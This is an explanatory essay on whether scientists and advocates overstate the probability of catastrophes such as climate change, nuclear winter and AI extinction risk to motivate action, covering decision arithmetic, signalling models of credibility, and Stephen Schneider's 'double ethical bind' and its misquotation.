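# Exaggerating the Probability of Catastrophe to Motivate Action, and What It Costs in Trust

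## What it means to exaggerate the chance of a catastrophe

A catastrophe probability is a stated chance that a named disaster will happen within a named period, such as a 5% chance that a levee fails in the next ten years or a 1% chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity this century. Scientists, officials, activists and forecasters publish such figures, and many more people imply them with words like "likely" or "imminent". Critics often accuse them of stating higher odds than they believe so that others will act. Climate scientists have faced this charge since at least 1989, when the climatologist Stephen Schneider spoke of a pull between being "effective" and being "honest". People who warn about artificial intelligence face it over p(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

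People who accuse a speaker of exaggerating usually also claim that exaggeration makes the public trust the speaker, and perhaps a whole field, less. Either claim can be true without the other, since a speaker can lose trust over an estimate she sincerely believed or keep it after making one up.

### Probability and stakes

Suppose a town can repair its levee for $10 million, and a flood would cost it $1 billion. An engineer puts the chance of a flood in the next decade at 5%. The expected loss is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, which is five times the cost of the repair, so the town should pay for it. Because the flood would cost 100 times as much as the repair, the repair is worth buying at any probability above 1%. This assumes the repair removes the danger completely. If it removes only half, the threshold doubles to 2%. The engineer doesn't need to say 50% to justify the repair, at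 least to a council that does the multiplication and accepts her cost estimates.

In this report, stakes-driven caution means acting on a low probability because the possible loss is very large, without overstating that probability. People do this when they insure their houses against fire. Someone who demands a great deal of action over a 5% risk is not claiming that the risk is higher, though opponents often think they are.

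A false 50% would also do practical damage, because the probability determines how much the town should spend on the levee as well as whether it should spend at all. It would justify spending up to $500 million, ten times what the engineer's real belief supports, and the town would have to take that money from its hospital or its roads.

Reasoning from stakes has its own weakness, because a large enough loss can justify almost anything. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. With billions of lives at stake, they write, even a 1% risk would support measures as drastic as stopping AI development, and nobody has a sound method for telling 1% from 0.01%.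 A reader commenting on their essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call the restrictions unnecessary either. That is fair, but a person who argues from the size of the loss still needs to explain how they arrived at its probability.

### How many false alarms one wolf is worth

Katja Grace, a researcher who works on AI risk, applies the same ratio to warnings in her post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*. If losing a flock to a wolf is a hundred times as bad as a needless alarm, it is worth raising up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack. Warnings are usually about very bad but improbable events, so most good warnings will not come true. Grace objects to treating every unfulfilled warning as a disgrace, which gives an advocate only one chance to raise the alarm and means they must be sure of the danger first. She suspects that this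 keeps people who see real risks from AI quiet. She proposes collecting long records of what a person or movement predicted and scoring them.

This is a good argument for warning early, but not for overstating the risk. If a wolf comes on one night in a hundred, a shepherd who says "1%" every night is exactly right. One who says "90%" every night has told his neighbours to expect about ten false alarms and given them ninety-nine. Grace also makes this distinction, calling the boy's lies in the original fable "definitely poor form".

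One of the replies to her post points out that the shepherd and his neighbours may disagree about how bad a wolf is. He may think it a hundred times worse than a wasted trip up the hill, while they, who own none of the sheep, think it only ten times worse. He then wants their help whenever he believes the chance of a wolf exceeds 1%, but they should get out of bed only when it exceeds 10%. If he believes the chance is between 1% and 10%, he won't get their help by telling the truth, so he has a reason to lie. The temptation to exaggerate comes from this gap between what a precaution is worth to the speaker and what it is worth to the people who must take it, and the gap is wide wherever one group bears the burden of protecting another.

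### What counts as exaggeration

Strategic exaggeration means stating or implying a higher probability than one believes in order to move an audience. An engineer who believes a levee has a 5% chance of failing but tells the council 50% is exaggerating strategically. A colleague who has inspected the same levee and believes 50% is giving a sincere estimate, even if he misread every instrument. The council can correct his mistake by checking his work, but checking the first engineer's work would reveal no error, because it supports the 5% she believes.

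Sincere estimates can be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this partly to selection, since people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophic risks are more likely to take up forecasting. They also point to how forecasts are scored. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives a zero chance to something that then happens takes an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset, while one who overstates a tiny risk loses almost nothing. A forecaster torn between 0.1% and 2% therefore has good reason to report 2%. This is a borderline case of exaggeration, because she shades the number upward on purpose, but stays within the range she believes and does it to protect her score.

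Selective emphasis is harder to classify. It means saying only true things but choosing the worst cases and leaving out the doubts. The engineer could describe the worst flood on record, pass round photographs of flooded streets and never mention the 5% probability, and the councillors might leave believing it was 50%. The economists Eilat and Neeman (2023), following earlier work by Joel Sobel, note that people can deceive without lying, as the engineer could with her photographs. They also note that a lie need not deceive. If the whole council knows that engineers multiply their risks by ten, the engineer can say 50% and deceive nobody. Selective emphasis becomes strategic exaggeration when the speaker means her audience to come away with a probability that she does not hold. That is very difficult to prove when she never stated a probability, and many public quarrels about alarmism are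 about whether a speaker intended to mislead in this way.

People who report an estimate can also exaggerate it, as when a scientist gives a range of 2% to 20% and a newspaper prints only the 20%. The only way to correct this is to go back to the scientist's original words. Strategic understatement, the opposite fault, means stating a lower risk than one believes in order to seem reasonable or to avoid frightening people. An expert who privately thinks 30% but says "a few percent" on television misleads the audience just as the engineer who says 50% does.

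### Evidence of intent

Whether a speaker exaggerated depends on what they believed, so a high estimate alone doesn't prove exaggeration. We also can't infer it just because the disaster didn't happen or the speaker stood to gain from alarm, since people with motives to exaggerate are sometimes just frightened.

The best evidence that someone has exaggerated is an admission, but it has to be read closely. A campaigner who says "we left out the caveats" has admitted only to selective emphasis. The next best evidence is a private figure that differs from the public one. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) examines a well-studied parallel in finance. Earlier research had found that stock analysts often publish over-optimistic recommendations, which generate trades from small investors, while passing useful information to a small circle of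 fund managers. An analyst who publishes "buy" and tells a client "sell" on the same morning does not believe both. For catastrophe warnings, the equivalent would be a different figure in an email, an internal report or a diary. The comparison works only when both figures were given at the same time and concern the same event and deadline. Figures for p(doom) often fail that test because speakers define the disaster differently and attach different time limits.

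Giving different numbers to different audiences is weaker evidence of the same kind. If the engineer tells other engineers 5% and tells donors 50% in the same month, she should explain the difference. She may have an innocent explanation, such as that the donors asked about the next century or that she saw a new survey in between.

Grace's scored records would help with only some of this. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart from their records with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome. We could therefore use a record to quickly identify someone who says 90% too often, but in practice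 not someone who turns one in a million into 1%. When the possible loss is extreme, that difference can decide the policy.

### The arithmetic of lost trust

Credibility here means how much a speaker's claim changes an audience's belief. We can calculate it in a simple case.

Suppose a stranger announces a 90% chance of disaster this year. The audience thinks the speaker is equally likely to be reliable, in which case the chance really is 90%, or an inflator who says 90% when the chance is 10%. It therefore estimates the chance of disaster at 50%, the average of the two. No disaster occurs that year. That outcome had a 10% chance if the speaker was reliable and a 90% chance if the speaker was an inflator. Since the audience considered both equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule now puts the chance that the speaker is reliable at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. If the same speaker announces a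 90% chance again, the audience estimates the chance of disaster at 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%.

Suppose a speaker says there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe this year. A reliable speaker means 10%, while an inflator means 1%. Both expect a year without one, with probabilities of 90% and 99%, so we learn little from such a year about which kind of speaker we heard.

| Stated risk | What an inflator means by it | Audience's first reading | Chance the speaker is reliable after a quiet year | Audience's second reading |
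|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 48% | 5.3% |

One failed "90%" warning would harm the speaker's standing as much as twenty-three "10%" warnings, each followed by a quiet year. That harm matters when someone has to decide whether to act. A council that acts on any risk above 20% would act on the first "90%" warning and ignore the second, which might be the true one. Even so, this falls short of a backfire, meaning a warning that leaves its audience less convinced, less trusting or less willing to act than no warning would have. At 18%, the audience may still be more worried than it was before anyone spoke.

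In this calculation, a speaker loses trust when the predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, whether or not the warning was honest. A sincere speaker whose 90% was exactly right will still see a quiet year one time in ten, and will then lose as much trust as the inflator, who sees one nine times in ten. One commenter on Grace's post argues that people who report their beliefs accurately need not worry about crying wolf. That may be true over a long career, but most speakers on catastrophe only ever see one or two of their warnings resolved, and luck matters a great deal over so few.

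The calculation also assumes that nobody acted. According to another reply to Grace, a correct warning that people heed prevents the disaster and then looks like a false alarm. If the precaution was certain to work, both kinds of speaker would have expected a quiet year, so the audience learns nothing about which kind it heard. Trust should then stay at 50%, but whether it does depends on the audience understanding why the year was quiet.

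### Why listeners mark warnings down

An audience that expects a speaker to exaggerate can give the speaker's claim less weight before any prediction has failed. Economists have studied the logic of this habit, called discounting here, for more than forty years.

In game theory, "cheap talk" means messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. When speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing from what the speaker says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyzes the cases in between. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the speaker knows the exact value but the listener learns only the broad range it falls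 in.

Their best-known example applies well to risks. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The listener wants to prepare for exactly that risk, and the speaker, who knows it, wants the listener to prepare as if it were ten points higher. Only two messages can then be credible, "below 30%" and "above 30%", which the listener takes as 15% and 65%, the midpoints of the two bands. The dividing line is 30% because a speaker who knows of a 30% risk wants the listener to prepare for 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. A third message, "above 80%", would not be credible. The listener would take it as 90%, and a speaker who knew of a 70% risk would send it too, because she would want the listener to prepare for 80%, which is closer to 90% than to 65%. So a speaker who knows that the risk is 95% cannot get the listener to prepare for more than 65%, however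 she phrases it. If she wanted the listener to overshoot by twenty-five points or more, the listener could learn nothing about the risk from any message she sent.

In real life, liars can face a fine, a guilty conscience or a ruined reputation. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a penalty that rises with the size of the lie and finds that nearly every speaker inflates anyway. Listeners expect this and adjust, so on average they aren't fooled. Speakers keep inflating because listeners would discount an honest claim too. Suppose an audience has learned that people in some field double their risk estimates. If a candid speaker believes the risk is 40% and says so, the audience will believe it is 20%. To convey 40% she must say 80%, and a colleague who believes 60% can't convey it at all, because he would have to say 120%. Kartik's model has a similar limit.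 Listeners can tell the milder cases apart, but not the gravest ones, which bunch together at the strongest available claims. Heavier penalties for lying reduce inflation and let listeners learn more, which gives candid speakers a selfish reason to want exaggerators exposed.

Concern for their reputation can keep people from exaggerating for a time. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of someone's motives and learns to trust them after they repeatedly provide accurate and useful information. In the same model, the trusted person sometimes gains more by misleading the listener than by protecting that trust. A possible catastrophe is an obvious occasion for this. A scientist who comes to fear the end of civilisation after thirty years of careful work may well see exaggerating the risk as a good use of her reputation.

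In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) build a model of this kind for climate warnings. Each of many emitters cares only about the harm to itself, while the expert cares about the harm to everyone and so wants each emitter to cut back more than it would choose to. The same mechanism applies to the shepherd. Suppose that on nights with strange noises his real estimate is equally often 2%, 5% or 11%. He wants help in all three cases and will say whatever brings it, so his neighbours can't trust what he says. They assume the average, 6%, which is below their 10% threshold, and stay in bed even on the 11% nights, when they would have come if they could have believed him.

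In the version with identical emitters, communication fails completely whenever the number of emitters is at least as large as the ratio of the worst possible harm per emitter to the mildest. If the worst case is ten times as bad as the mildest, ten emitters are enough. The experts then "speak into the wind" because the audience is suspicious of them, even if they never lie. Colo and Pommey stress that they believe real climate scientists tell the truth.

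This is too bleak a description of climate science, and the paper acknowledges much of the reason. It leaves out scientific reputation, treats the experts as one voice and assumes that nobody can verify what they say. Colo and Pommey think these conditions best fit the late 1980s and early 1990s. Kartik also notes that people in experiments often convey more information than cheap-talk theory allows. Still, the mechanism explains why an audience may doubt a speaker solely because it can see that she would want more action than it does at any level of risk. The accuser and the accused both tend to miss this.

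There is also an economic case for exaggerating. Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements*, note that news media and some environmental groups seem to overstate climate damage, and ask what good this might do. In their model, once the facts are fixed, overstatement draws more countries into a climate treaty and raises global welfare. Judged before anyone knows the facts, its effect on membership and welfare could be positive or negative. Exaggeration may therefore help in a particular case, but it is doubtful as a policy.

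### The one-sided record of extinction warnings

Every warning of human extinction whose date has passed was a false alarm. This would be true however good the warnings were, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. The essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes from this that failed doomsday predictions should not reassure anyone. It relies on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argues that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the rate of catastrophes that destroy their observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody would have survived to observe.

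In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that no one can observe a history in which a catastrophe ended all life, but denies that this matters for estimating the risk. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had other evidence. He imagines an Earth where supervolcanoes erupt at an unknown rate and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Someone born late in its history counts the past eruptions, none of which ended all life. Given that life survived, the true rate is probably higher than the observed rate, because survivors tend to come from lucky histories. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low. Thomas finds that these two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a fair guide. To test the intuition, he adds a Martian who studies the same record. The Martian would exist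 whatever happened on Earth, so it has no survivorship effect to correct for, and it should reach the same estimate as the Earthling.

Thomas has the better argument. If survival could never count against a forecast of extinction, someone could announce a 90% chance of extinction every January and never lose credibility. A year without extinction lowers confidence in the same speaker from 50% to 10%, by the same calculation as a year without a flood.

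Extinction would, however, leave no one to credit a correct warning. If the stranger had given a 90% chance of a flood, and the flood had come, the chance that the stranger was reliable would have risen from 50% to 90%. Flood forecasters sometimes gain trust this way, which makes up for their false alarms. People who warn of extinction never will, so their standing can only stay level or fall. It falls slowly for those who state small risks and very fast for those who state large ones.

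A long record of survival is also evidence only about dangers that were present throughout. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. From this fact alone, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. If the chance were one in 14,000, a species would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting that long. The bound covers asteroids, volcanoes and natural hazards that nobody has thought of yet, but not a technology that is ten years old. Someone who warns about such a technology can build a checkable record only by also giving probabilities for smaller, earlier events that would leave people alive to check the forecasts.

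## Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind"

In 1988, the climate modeller Stephen Schneider (1945–2010) worried that the public might judge people who warned about a new danger by a single season's weather. Heat, drought and fires had struck the United States that year and put the greenhouse effect on the covers of the news weeklies. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, an editorial for *Climatic Change*, the journal he had founded, Schneider (1988) welcomed the attention to a risk he had long argued was plausible, but he thought the coverage was poor. Television showed burning forests and explained the science with a ten-second graphic of coloured arrows. Only the better stories mentioned any doubt about blaming one year's weather on a global trend, even though the more immediate cause of the May and June drought was a displaced jet stream that carried storms into Canada.

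Schneider feared that the next summer might be cold and wet, which he called "by no means a remote possibility". Scientists could then lose the public's attention and "some of our credibility as well" over a claim that reporters had made more firmly than most researchers would have.

Schneider went on to describe a "double ethical bind". The scientific method requires scientists to keep testing ideas and to state their uncertainties. Most scientists also want to make the world better, and Schneider thought this wish obliged them to admit their values openly and work to promote them. A twenty-second television spot might reach 50 million Americans, but it left no time for hedged statements. He described the bind as "groping to find the balance between being effective and being honest", and he had no formula for resolving it. He also didn't think scientists could escape it by refusing interviews,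 because other people would then explain their work, perhaps badly.

Schneider's own solution was to use a metaphor, picturing a region's summer weather as a roll of "climatic dice" with, say, 120 faces, some warm, some cold, some wet and some dry. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. One roll can't show whether the dice are loaded, so the summer of 1988 proved nothing by itself, but over many rolls the warm faces should come up more often.

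The dice metaphor is accurate as well as short, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40 of the 120 faces are hot and 40 are cold, and warming turns 20 of the cold faces hot. A hot summer then has a one-in-three chance with fair dice and a one-in-two chance with loaded ones. Someone who initially thinks fair and loaded dice are equally likely should put the chance of loading at 60% after one hot summer and 88% after five in a row. A single cold summer should lower it from 50% to 33%, but would not rule out loading, since even the loaded dice produce a cold summer one year in six. A scientist who had talked about dice in 1988 could have explained this after a cold 1989, which would have been much harder for one who had simply blamed the drought on global warming.

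Schneider added that waiting for more evidence is risky because greenhouse gases keep building up. He wrote that whether to act before the odds are clear is a value judgement that science can't test.

### The *Discover* interview

The editorial appeared in an academic journal. In October 1989 Schneider made the same point to the writer Jonathan Schell in an interview for the popular magazine *Discover*, and critics have quoted it ever since. Schneider (1996) reprinted the full nine-sentence passage.

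Schneider begins by saying that scientists are "ethically bound to the scientific method". They promise the whole truth, so they "must include all the doubts". This is much stricter than ordinary honesty, which permits a short answer. But he adds that scientists are "human beings as well", and like most people they want a better world, which for them means working to reduce the risk of "potentially disastrous climatic change". To do that, he says, they need broad public support, which requires "loads of media coverage".

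In the sixth sentence, which made him notorious, Schneider says that scientists therefore "have to" present the public with "scary scenarios", simplify and dramatize their claims, and say little about their own doubts. "Have to" can express a duty, but it can also express a constraint, as it does in "you have to shout to be heard in a bar". If Schneider meant a duty, he was contradicting what he had said a few lines earlier about including all the doubts, but if he meant a constraint, he was describing what the media demand in exchange for airtime.

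He then calls the conflict a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. He says each scientist has to decide on "the right balance" between "being effective and being honest", and ends: "I hope that means being both."

Without that last line, the passage ends with each scientist deciding how much honesty to give up, and readers miss Schneider's hope that nobody will have to give up any. Cutting the opening changes the meaning even more, because readers who never see the duty to state every doubt will take the scary scenarios for Schneider's advice rather than one half of a conflict.

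Even the sixth sentence describes selective emphasis, which would be strategic exaggeration only if the scientist wanted the audience to overestimate the probability.

### Julian Simon's quotation

The economist Julian Simon believed that almost every measure of human welfare was improving and that most environmental alarm was mistaken. In *Resources and Population*, a March 1996 article for the American Physical Society's newspaper, he wrote that he didn't blame people for a wrong warning unless they were wilfully ignorant or dishonest. He said some forecasters exaggerated knowingly, and he quoted Schneider as his example. His quotation began by saying that scientists should "consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon also left out the sentence about the double ethical bind and Schneider's final hope of being both effective and honest.

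Simon told the editor about the false sentence after the issue had come out, and the newspaper gave Schneider space to reply. Schneider complained that even the corrected quotation was misleading, and that he had explained the context to Simon months earlier, when they debated on Australian television. He wrote that he had expressed disdain for communication by soundbite in the interview. His critics also never mentioned his two remedies. He recommended that scientists use metaphors that "succinctly convey both urgency and uncertainty" and produce a range of writings, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats.

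The dice are an example of a metaphor that can do this. The range of writings would help the public less, since few of the 50 million people who see a television spot will go on to read the book. But it does let anyone check a scientist's honesty by comparing the short version with the long one.

The dispute also produced some evidence that Schneider believed his own forecasts, because he offered to bet on them. Simon had a standing offer to bet that any trend in material human welfare would improve. Schneider and the biologist Paul Ehrlich offered to bet that fifteen environmental trends would get worse. Simon refused, saying that he did not bet on physical conditions such as the ozone layer.

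Schneider's correction did not stop the misquotation. In *Google and the quote doctors*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2005) traced one shortened version from the sociologist Frank Furedi back to a *Guardian* article by Dick Taverne, and from there, he guessed, to *The Economist* and the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, who had printed the full passage in a footnote. DeSmog, a website that tracks opposition to climate policy, compared a 2014 court brief with the original. The lawyers quoted nearly the whole passage, but they included Simon's invented words and dropped the last line. They cited Schneider's 1996 reply, where he had put the invented words in brackets to show that he never said them.

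John Q observes that these critics did what they accused Schneider of doing. They believed he was a dangerous scaremonger, and they left out the awkward qualifications that came with their best evidence.

### What the full passage concedes

John Q calls the complete passage "unexceptional", but several of his readers disagreed. A forensic scientist wrote that hoping to be honest isn't good enough. When he testifies in court, he volunteers the limitations of his results before the other side can ask about them, because his living depends on people believing him. He would not have objected if Schneider had said that scientists feel these temptations and must resist them. Another reader answered that anyone who takes Schneider's remark about scary scenarios as an instruction must take his remark about caveats as one too.

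An astronomer defended Schneider with an example from his own work. He doubted some new measurements of the Sun's composition. In his papers he set out the alternatives with the proper qualifications, but he would happily tell a reporter that the new figures were simply wrong, because he thought so. His example is a good defence of simplifying, but not of keeping quiet about serious doubts, which is what Schneider's phrase "little mention of any doubts we might have" seems to describe.

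The 1988 editorial contains evidence for both sides. Schneider complains about television and worries about losing credibility, which suggests that he disliked the pressure he described. But even with no interviewer condensing his words, he wrote of "uneasy trade-offs among worthy but conflicting values". He wanted phrases that would not do "too much damage" to the science, which implies that he would accept a little damage and was weighing accuracy against another goal, and the editorial doesn't end with a hope of achieving both.

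In his 1996 reply, Schneider explained that by "being honest" he had meant covering all the caveats in depth, and by "being effective" he had meant presenting all the plausible threats. By that definition, nobody can be fully honest in twenty seconds, so scientists have to leave things out, but they don't have to say anything false. This explanation fits the strict standard at the start of the *Discover* passage, and it is probably what he meant. But most people don't use the word "honest" that way, and Schneider chose the word. Simon could have reasonably criticized the real passage without adding anything to it.

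In *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, the climate scientist Judith Curry argues that scientists face the bind only if they want to influence policy, not if they simply explain their latest findings. She is right that wanting to persuade makes the problem much worse. But a researcher with no interest in policy still has to choose which caveats to keep when a reporter wants one sentence.

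### Whether high stakes justify exaggeration

Critics often treat Schneider as a spokesman for an argument that he never made. It would go like this:

1. A catastrophe is possible, and even at its true probability it is worth a great effort to prevent.
2. People who hear the true probability, with all the doubts attached, will not make that effort.
3. They will make it if scientists tell them the probability is higher.
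4. The deception will do less harm than it prevents, even after counting the trust that scientists lose.
5. Scientists may deceive people when this does more good than harm.

If all five are true, scientists may exaggerate the danger.

Schneider believed that a modest probability can justify a great effort. Shortly before he died, he told an Australian television audience that he didn't take "10% risks" with the systems that keep the planet alive, and that this was a personal value. Curry reprints the exchange. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty*, a critique of climate advocacy, likewise argues that uncertainty about the damage was always reason enough to cut emissions, and criticizes advocates for later claiming certainty. If the real odds justify the effort, a scientist can argue for it honestly.

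An honest account of the risk may still fail to motivate action. According to the *Asterisk* essay, most survey respondents accept mainstream climate science but show little willingness to pay for climate policies. This could mean that they underestimate the risk. Or they may understand it and care less about the loss than the scientist does, like the shepherd's neighbours, who owned none of the sheep. In that case, inflating the probability would trick them into acting on someone else's values rather than correct a mistake. Schneider urged scientists to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific issues, while "what to do" is a value choice. A scientist who overstates the odds to get the choice she wants breaks this rule.

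A journalist who commented on John Q's post offered a cleverer defence. He argued that the public assumes everything is fine until it hears otherwise, so making a fuss is justified if it moves people closer to the truth. This would permit a loud warning, and perhaps even an inflated one, if the audience ended up with an accurate belief. But the speaker would have to know how much each listener would discount the claim. A sceptic who is told 90% may believe 30%, while a frightened teenager may believe the full 90%.

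Nobody can be sure that exaggeration will succeed, either. When Schneider feared a cold summer in 1988, he was worried that overselling would fail. Simon knew of no evidence that false warnings do more good than harm. On the blog RealClimate, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt writes that no scientist knows for certain what their public statements will lead to, since a bold claim may widen the debate or provoke a backlash, and both have happened. This uncertainty is a serious problem for someone who wants to justify a deception by its results, but less so for someone who says what she believes, because she has a reason to say it whatever follows.

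Schneider wrote in 1996 that he disapproved of the "ends justify the means" philosophy and had campaigned against it. Anyone who uses that philosophy to excuse deception about climate change also has to consider how other people will use it. One commenter bet that he could find a close parallel to the *Discover* passage from a scriptwriter for George W. Bush, about Saddam Hussein's weapons.

High stakes can even count against exaggeration. In a *Foreign Affairs* article warning about the effects of nuclear war, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) held that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about lesser matters. This is compatible with taking precautions against a 10% risk, because a scientist can be especially careful about the probability she announces while arguing that even a small one is enough to act on.

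The communication researcher Chris Russill, whose paper Curry quotes at length, praises Schneider for insisting that scientists admit their values and say how much proof they think a policy needs. He also praises him for later distinguishing probabilities based on long records, like the odds of a die, from those based on expert judgement about systems too complex to measure fully. But Russill sees a problem with relying on events like the 1988 drought to persuade people. Precaution means acting before the damage is visible, and people who respond only to visible damage are still taking a wait-and-see approach.

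Russill's main reservation is that Schneider taught scientists to work within the media's rules without challenging them, which he calls a "coping strategy for difficult circumstances". He also worries that Schneider's approach to uncertainty could extend scientists' authority over questions that ordinary people now judge for themselves. This concern weakens the rule about keeping the odds separate from the choice, because when the odds depend on judgement, a scientist's values can affect the number without any intent to deceive, and the audience can't easily separate the values from the estimate.

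### The nuclear winter revision

Schneider's conduct, especially when new results weakened a frightening claim, is better evidence of his principles than his replies to critics. In 1983 Sagan and four colleagues, led by Richard Turco, calculated that smoke from burning cities after a large nuclear war could cool land in the northern hemisphere by as much as 35°C, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. Schneider and Starley Thompson, working at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, re-examined the result with three-dimensional climate models that included the heat stored in the oceans and the movement of smoke by winds. They also tested how much the season of the war mattered.

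Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, presented lower estimates of nuclear winter's cooling in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had published his warning. According to Santer and Ehrlich (2014), in *Stephen Schneider*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, the two men's 1988 review put the typical summer cooling over land at 5–15°C, down from earlier estimates of 25–30°C. They compared the new figure to the change from summer to autumn. They still wrote that cold, fallout, ozone loss and the collapse of basic services might together threaten more people than the explosions, and they did not call nuclear war safe for countries that weren't bombed.

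Few causes have higher stakes. If Schneider had believed that high stakes justify exaggeration, he would have had good reason to leave the larger numbers alone. He had also corrected himself before. In 1971 he and Ishtiaque Rasool suggested that cooling from airborne particles could outweigh greenhouse warming, and within a few years he published an explanation of why this was wrong. Later, he and Richard Moss wrote guidance for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, on how its authors should express their confidence in a finding.

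The memoir is a friendly source, since Ehrlich was Schneider's partner in the proposed bet with Simon, but the publications it describes are a matter of record. Those publications are limited evidence about the bind, which concerns what scientists do with twenty seconds, because Schneider had many pages for each correction. In the 2010 Australian broadcast, which is more relevant, a man in the audience complained that he had never heard an IPCC scientist tell an environmentalist to tone it down. Schneider answered that he had been doing so for forty years and conceded that some people in his field overstate while others understate. He told the audience that "end of the world" and "good for you" were the two least likely outcomes.

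His revision did little to protect the reputation of nuclear winter research. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critic's blog post, collects some of the reactions. George Rathjens of MIT called it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject was "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". That November, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*.

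Sagan had raised the possibility of human extinction, and later models gave much less support for it. But a lower estimate in 1986 doesn't prove that Sagan overstated his beliefs in 1983. It was also premature to dismiss nuclear winter. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided after a National Academies report on the subject. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, argue that even a limited nuclear war could disrupt the climate and the world's food supply.

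### The reverse bind

Some climate scientists think their field understates the danger. The climatologist James Hansen came to this view after testifying in a lawsuit that car makers had brought against California. He said the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing, and the car makers' lawyer told him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't, though he had sensed from conversations and emails that glaciologists were deeply worried about the ice sheets.

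In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) blames scientists' reticence on a pressure he names after John Mercer, who warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, even though it wasn't clear who was right. He also thought cautious scientists found it easier to get funding. After he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research, specifically criticizing the paper.

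Hansen admits he could not see how to prove any of this. But one of his anecdotes suggests a gap between what scientists believed and what they said in public. In the late 1980s he told Congress that human-made warming had begun. The journalist Richard Kerr then attended a scientific meeting in Amherst, Massachusetts, where participants told him that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. They were bothered that a colleague was telling Congress things "we are reluctant to say ourselves". These scientists had kept quiet about what they believed, which is milder than publicly stating a lower probability than they believed. Some of them may have thought that a conclusion they held as only probable was too uncertain for testimony, even if they would vote for it in a secret ballot.

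It is often hard to tell reticence from reasonable doubt, as Hansen's own forecast illustrates. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18–59 cm this century. This range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC could not evaluate them. The report said so, but many news reports announced that the expected rise had fallen. Hansen calculated that if the ice sheets added 1 cm in the decade from 2005, and that amount doubled every decade, the total after nine decades would be 511 cm (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 256), or about five metres. If the amount doubled every twenty years, the total would be only 52 cm. Hansen acknowledged that he couldn't prove his doubling time, though he was confident that it gave a better estimate than a linear projection. A glaciologist who declined to endorse five metres may have been timid, or may just have had no way to choose between ten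 years and twenty.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue more broadly in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists, though often accused of alarmism, have been conservative, and that IPCC assessments under-predicted at least some of the main features of warming. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and list scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion among its possible causes. If they are right, most of these scientists sincerely held estimates that their training had lowered, and weren't understating the risk strategically, but the public would still receive a figure that was too low.

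Schmidt is unconvinced, because he thinks the examples in both papers show that scientists prefer effects they can calculate to effects they can only describe, and that they should state their caveats better. He also points to colleagues who made dramatic claims. In the 2010s, some extended a curve to predict that Arctic sea ice was about to vanish, and Schmidt criticized them because the prediction had no physical basis. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, reviewers also dispute the idea that the field got things badly wrong. One of them, Alexis Berg of Harvard, says that scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

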